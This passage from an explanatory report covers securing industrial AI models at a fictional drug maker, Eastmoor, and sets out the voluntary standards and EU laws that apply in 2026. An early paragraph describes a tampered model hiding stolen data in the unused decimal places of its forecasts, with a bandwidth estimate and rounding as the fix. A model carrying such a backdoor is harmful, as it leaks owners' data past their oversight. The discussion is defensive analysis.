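- **Vendor links.** If equipment needs the manufacturer's cloud to work, the owner has to open a conduit or do without the feature. Zoning can limit the connection to one address but has no say in what the manufacturer does with the data.

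A tampered model could hide stolen data in forecasts that look normal. Suppose the forecaster returns a failure probability with six decimal places every minute, and planners use only the first two. The last four digits have 10,000 possible values, so they can carry about 13.3 bits per forecast. Over a day's 1,440 forecasts, that is roughly 2.4 kilobytes, enough for a page of a recipe. The attacker would also need someone at the receiving end who could read the forecasts, and there is no known case of this in a plant. Eastmoor can close most of the channel with little effort by rounding every forecast to two decimal places before it leaves the server.

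Zoning also has little effect on corruption inside a zone. An intruder on one controller can send false readings to the anomaly detector over a connection that the plant needs constantly.

Reynolds was asked about AI embedded in control systems and answered that there was "little" risk, not none. IEC 62443 covers accounts, data integrity and recovery as well as network layout, but Reynolds's argument rests on blocked connections, which can't support so broad a conclusion. CISA's April guide calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in a plant but adds that it is not foolproof, since people misconfigure networks and write rules that allow too much. Even a correctly enforced rule can leave a way out, as the approved address in EchoLeak did. Zones at Eastmoor also can't protect the copies of the forecaster at thirty-nine other sites.

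### What is binding in December 2026

The AI security standards that CISA and its partners point to come from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The current one is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). This standard and similar UK and US documents are voluntary. The EU has binding laws, but their main requirements for AI security don't apply yet.

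| Document | Status | Industrial models covered | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223, successor to TS 104 223 | Voluntary | Nearly any model in real use | Risk analysis, security tests, audit trail |
| UK code of practice for AI cyber security | Voluntary | Much the same | Much the same |
| NIST's AI control profiles | Voluntary for private companies | Predictive models, language models and agents | Evidence that the chosen controls are in place |
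| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems, mainly those with a role in safety | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law; applies from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | AI with a safety function in machines | Conformity assessment of the machine |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law; reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Models sold in the EU as part of a software or hardware product | Risk assessment, technical documentation, component list |

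General security rules for infrastructure and industry still apply to a plant's AI systems, as they do to its other computers.

#### The ETSI standard and its relatives

ETSI published the first version, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It contains 13 principles and 72 provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI adopted the successor, EN 304 223, as a full European standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

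The standard's change in status didn't make it law. The catalogue page from the Estonian standards body EVS, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard. A company that follows the standard has a good argument that it took reasonable care, but it can't assume that it complies with the AI Act.

ETSI assigns duties by role. For the forecaster, the supplier is the developer and Eastmoor is the system operator. If Eastmoor built its own anomaly detector, it has both roles, and it is also a data custodian because it controls access to the historian.

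ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The standard requires companies to give an AI system only the permissions it needs, log what the system and its users do, and create and test a recovery plan. It also requires developers who offer a model as an online service to use controls such as query limits. But it only recommends that companies consider membership inference and model inversion when they analyse threats, and that developers check whether a model's outputs let users reconstruct its training data. Eastmoor's supplier could therefore meet every requirement without running the leakage test that the forecaster failed. If Eastmoor cites the standard in its contract, it should turn those recommendations into requirements.

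A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms. The main standard recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them.

According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the ETSI standard builds on the UK government's code of practice and on earlier British and American guidelines. A company that follows the standard will therefore find little new in the UK code, which comes with an implementation guide.

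In the United States, NIST has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in 2025 it began adapting its general security controls to AI. In August it proposed sets of controls, called overlays, for language-model assistants, predictive models and agents. In December it released a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Neither was final at the end of 2025, so a contract that cites either should name the version. Federal agencies have to follow many of NIST's general controls, but a private factory has to do so only if a contract or another rule requires it.

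#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Providers must address threats including poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality where appropriate, but the article does not specify how well a system must resist them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

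Annex III includes safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity, gas and water, so a model that helps keep a power grid within safe limits may be high-risk. That entry doesn't cover Eastmoor, which makes medicines. But Annex I covers pressure equipment, so a detector sold as a safety device for one of Eastmoor's reactor vessels could be high-risk if the vessel needs an outside assessment.

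The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union's explanatory recitals exclude systems that only optimise performance or check aspects of quality unrelated to safety, so the inspection camera at the lighter manufacturer probably falls outside the Act's strict rules. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A model that adjusts reactor temperature to save energy has no safety purpose, but the reactor might overheat if the model failed, so its provider can't avoid the rules just by calling it an optimiser.

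The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in late November 2026. Legal 500 reports that, under the draft, involving a person in the decision doesn't by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model of system, so a manufacturer that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting Article 15. An exempt detector that a plant retrains every month would lose the exemption if retraining counts as a significant change in design.

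The amendment also took machinery out of the AI Act's main technical rules. The Machinery Regulation will cover AI with a safety function in machines, such as a camera that detects people near a robot. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but its requirements for high-risk AI will follow in a separate act by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect those in the AI Act, including Article 15, and EUROGIP notes that their practical effect will depend on wording that is not yet known.

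All these categories are based on danger to people and property, or on people's rights, not on how secret the training data are. Article 15 may therefore never apply to Eastmoor's forecaster, even though it contains traces of forty companies' operations.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act fills part of this gap because it covers products with software, whether or not they affect safety. Under the text the EU adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027 they must also design products securely, supply security updates, and keep a risk assessment and a list of software components.

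The law would cover the forecaster, which a supplier sells as a product, if the supplier places it on the EU market. It would not cover an anomaly detector that Eastmoor built for its own use, and it generally would not cover a language model offered only as an online service. The law should help most with the infected files and unpatched servers described earlier. It has no specific test for what data a model retains, but a supplier that knows its product exposes customers' data would find it hard to leave that out of the risk assessment.

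### When a model is itself personal data

European data protection law gives people rights over data that relate to them. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argue in *Algorithms that remember* that these rights can extend to a trained model. The law treats pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, as personal data because someone with the key can restore the names. A model vulnerable to inversion resembles such a dataset because it holds the training records in disguised form, and other information about the same people serves as the key. If one company has both the model and that information, and the attack works, the model would be personal data too. Veale and colleagues also saw legal grounds for this conclusion when different parties hold the model and the information.

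They were cautious about how well such attacks worked in practice, and in 2018 they knew of none outside research. Regulators have since moved closer to their view. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data need not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

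Some industrial models could meet these conditions, such as a forecaster trained on household electricity meter readings, which can identify people. Eastmoor's assistant could too if the company fine-tuned it on work orders that name technicians and record their mistakes. The technicians might then have rights to see or erase what the model holds about them, and Eastmoor would have to justify how long it kept the model. Results from membership inference and extraction tests would be the natural evidence for or against a model meeting the conditions.

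Compressor pressures relate to a machine, so none of this helps Eastmoor with the forecaster. Eastmoor can't demand erasure from the supplier as a person could. Veale and colleagues note that lawyers have usually treated models as intellectual property, mainly trade secrets, and the same applies to Eastmoor's readings.

Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The EU's 2016 directive also lets people study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to. A competitor that bought the forecaster might therefore be free to attack its own copy and keep whatever it learned about Eastmoor. A duty not to do this would usually have to come from the competitor's contract with the supplier, because Eastmoor has no contract with the competitor.

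Eastmoor's agreement with the supplier should therefore require it to:

- use Eastmoor's readings only for models that Eastmoor has approved;
- forbid every other customer to copy the model or to test it for training data;
- run a whole-site leakage test on each version, and show Eastmoor the result before release; and
- leave Eastmoor's records out of future versions on request, and replace the copies that other customers hold.

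The last promise is hard to keep once forty companies have the file, and their contracts do not bind an outsider who steals it. Eastmoor would also have to prove a breach, which is difficult when the attack happens on someone else's computer. Its best evidence would be the invented records described earlier, if it had planted them in its data before the leak.
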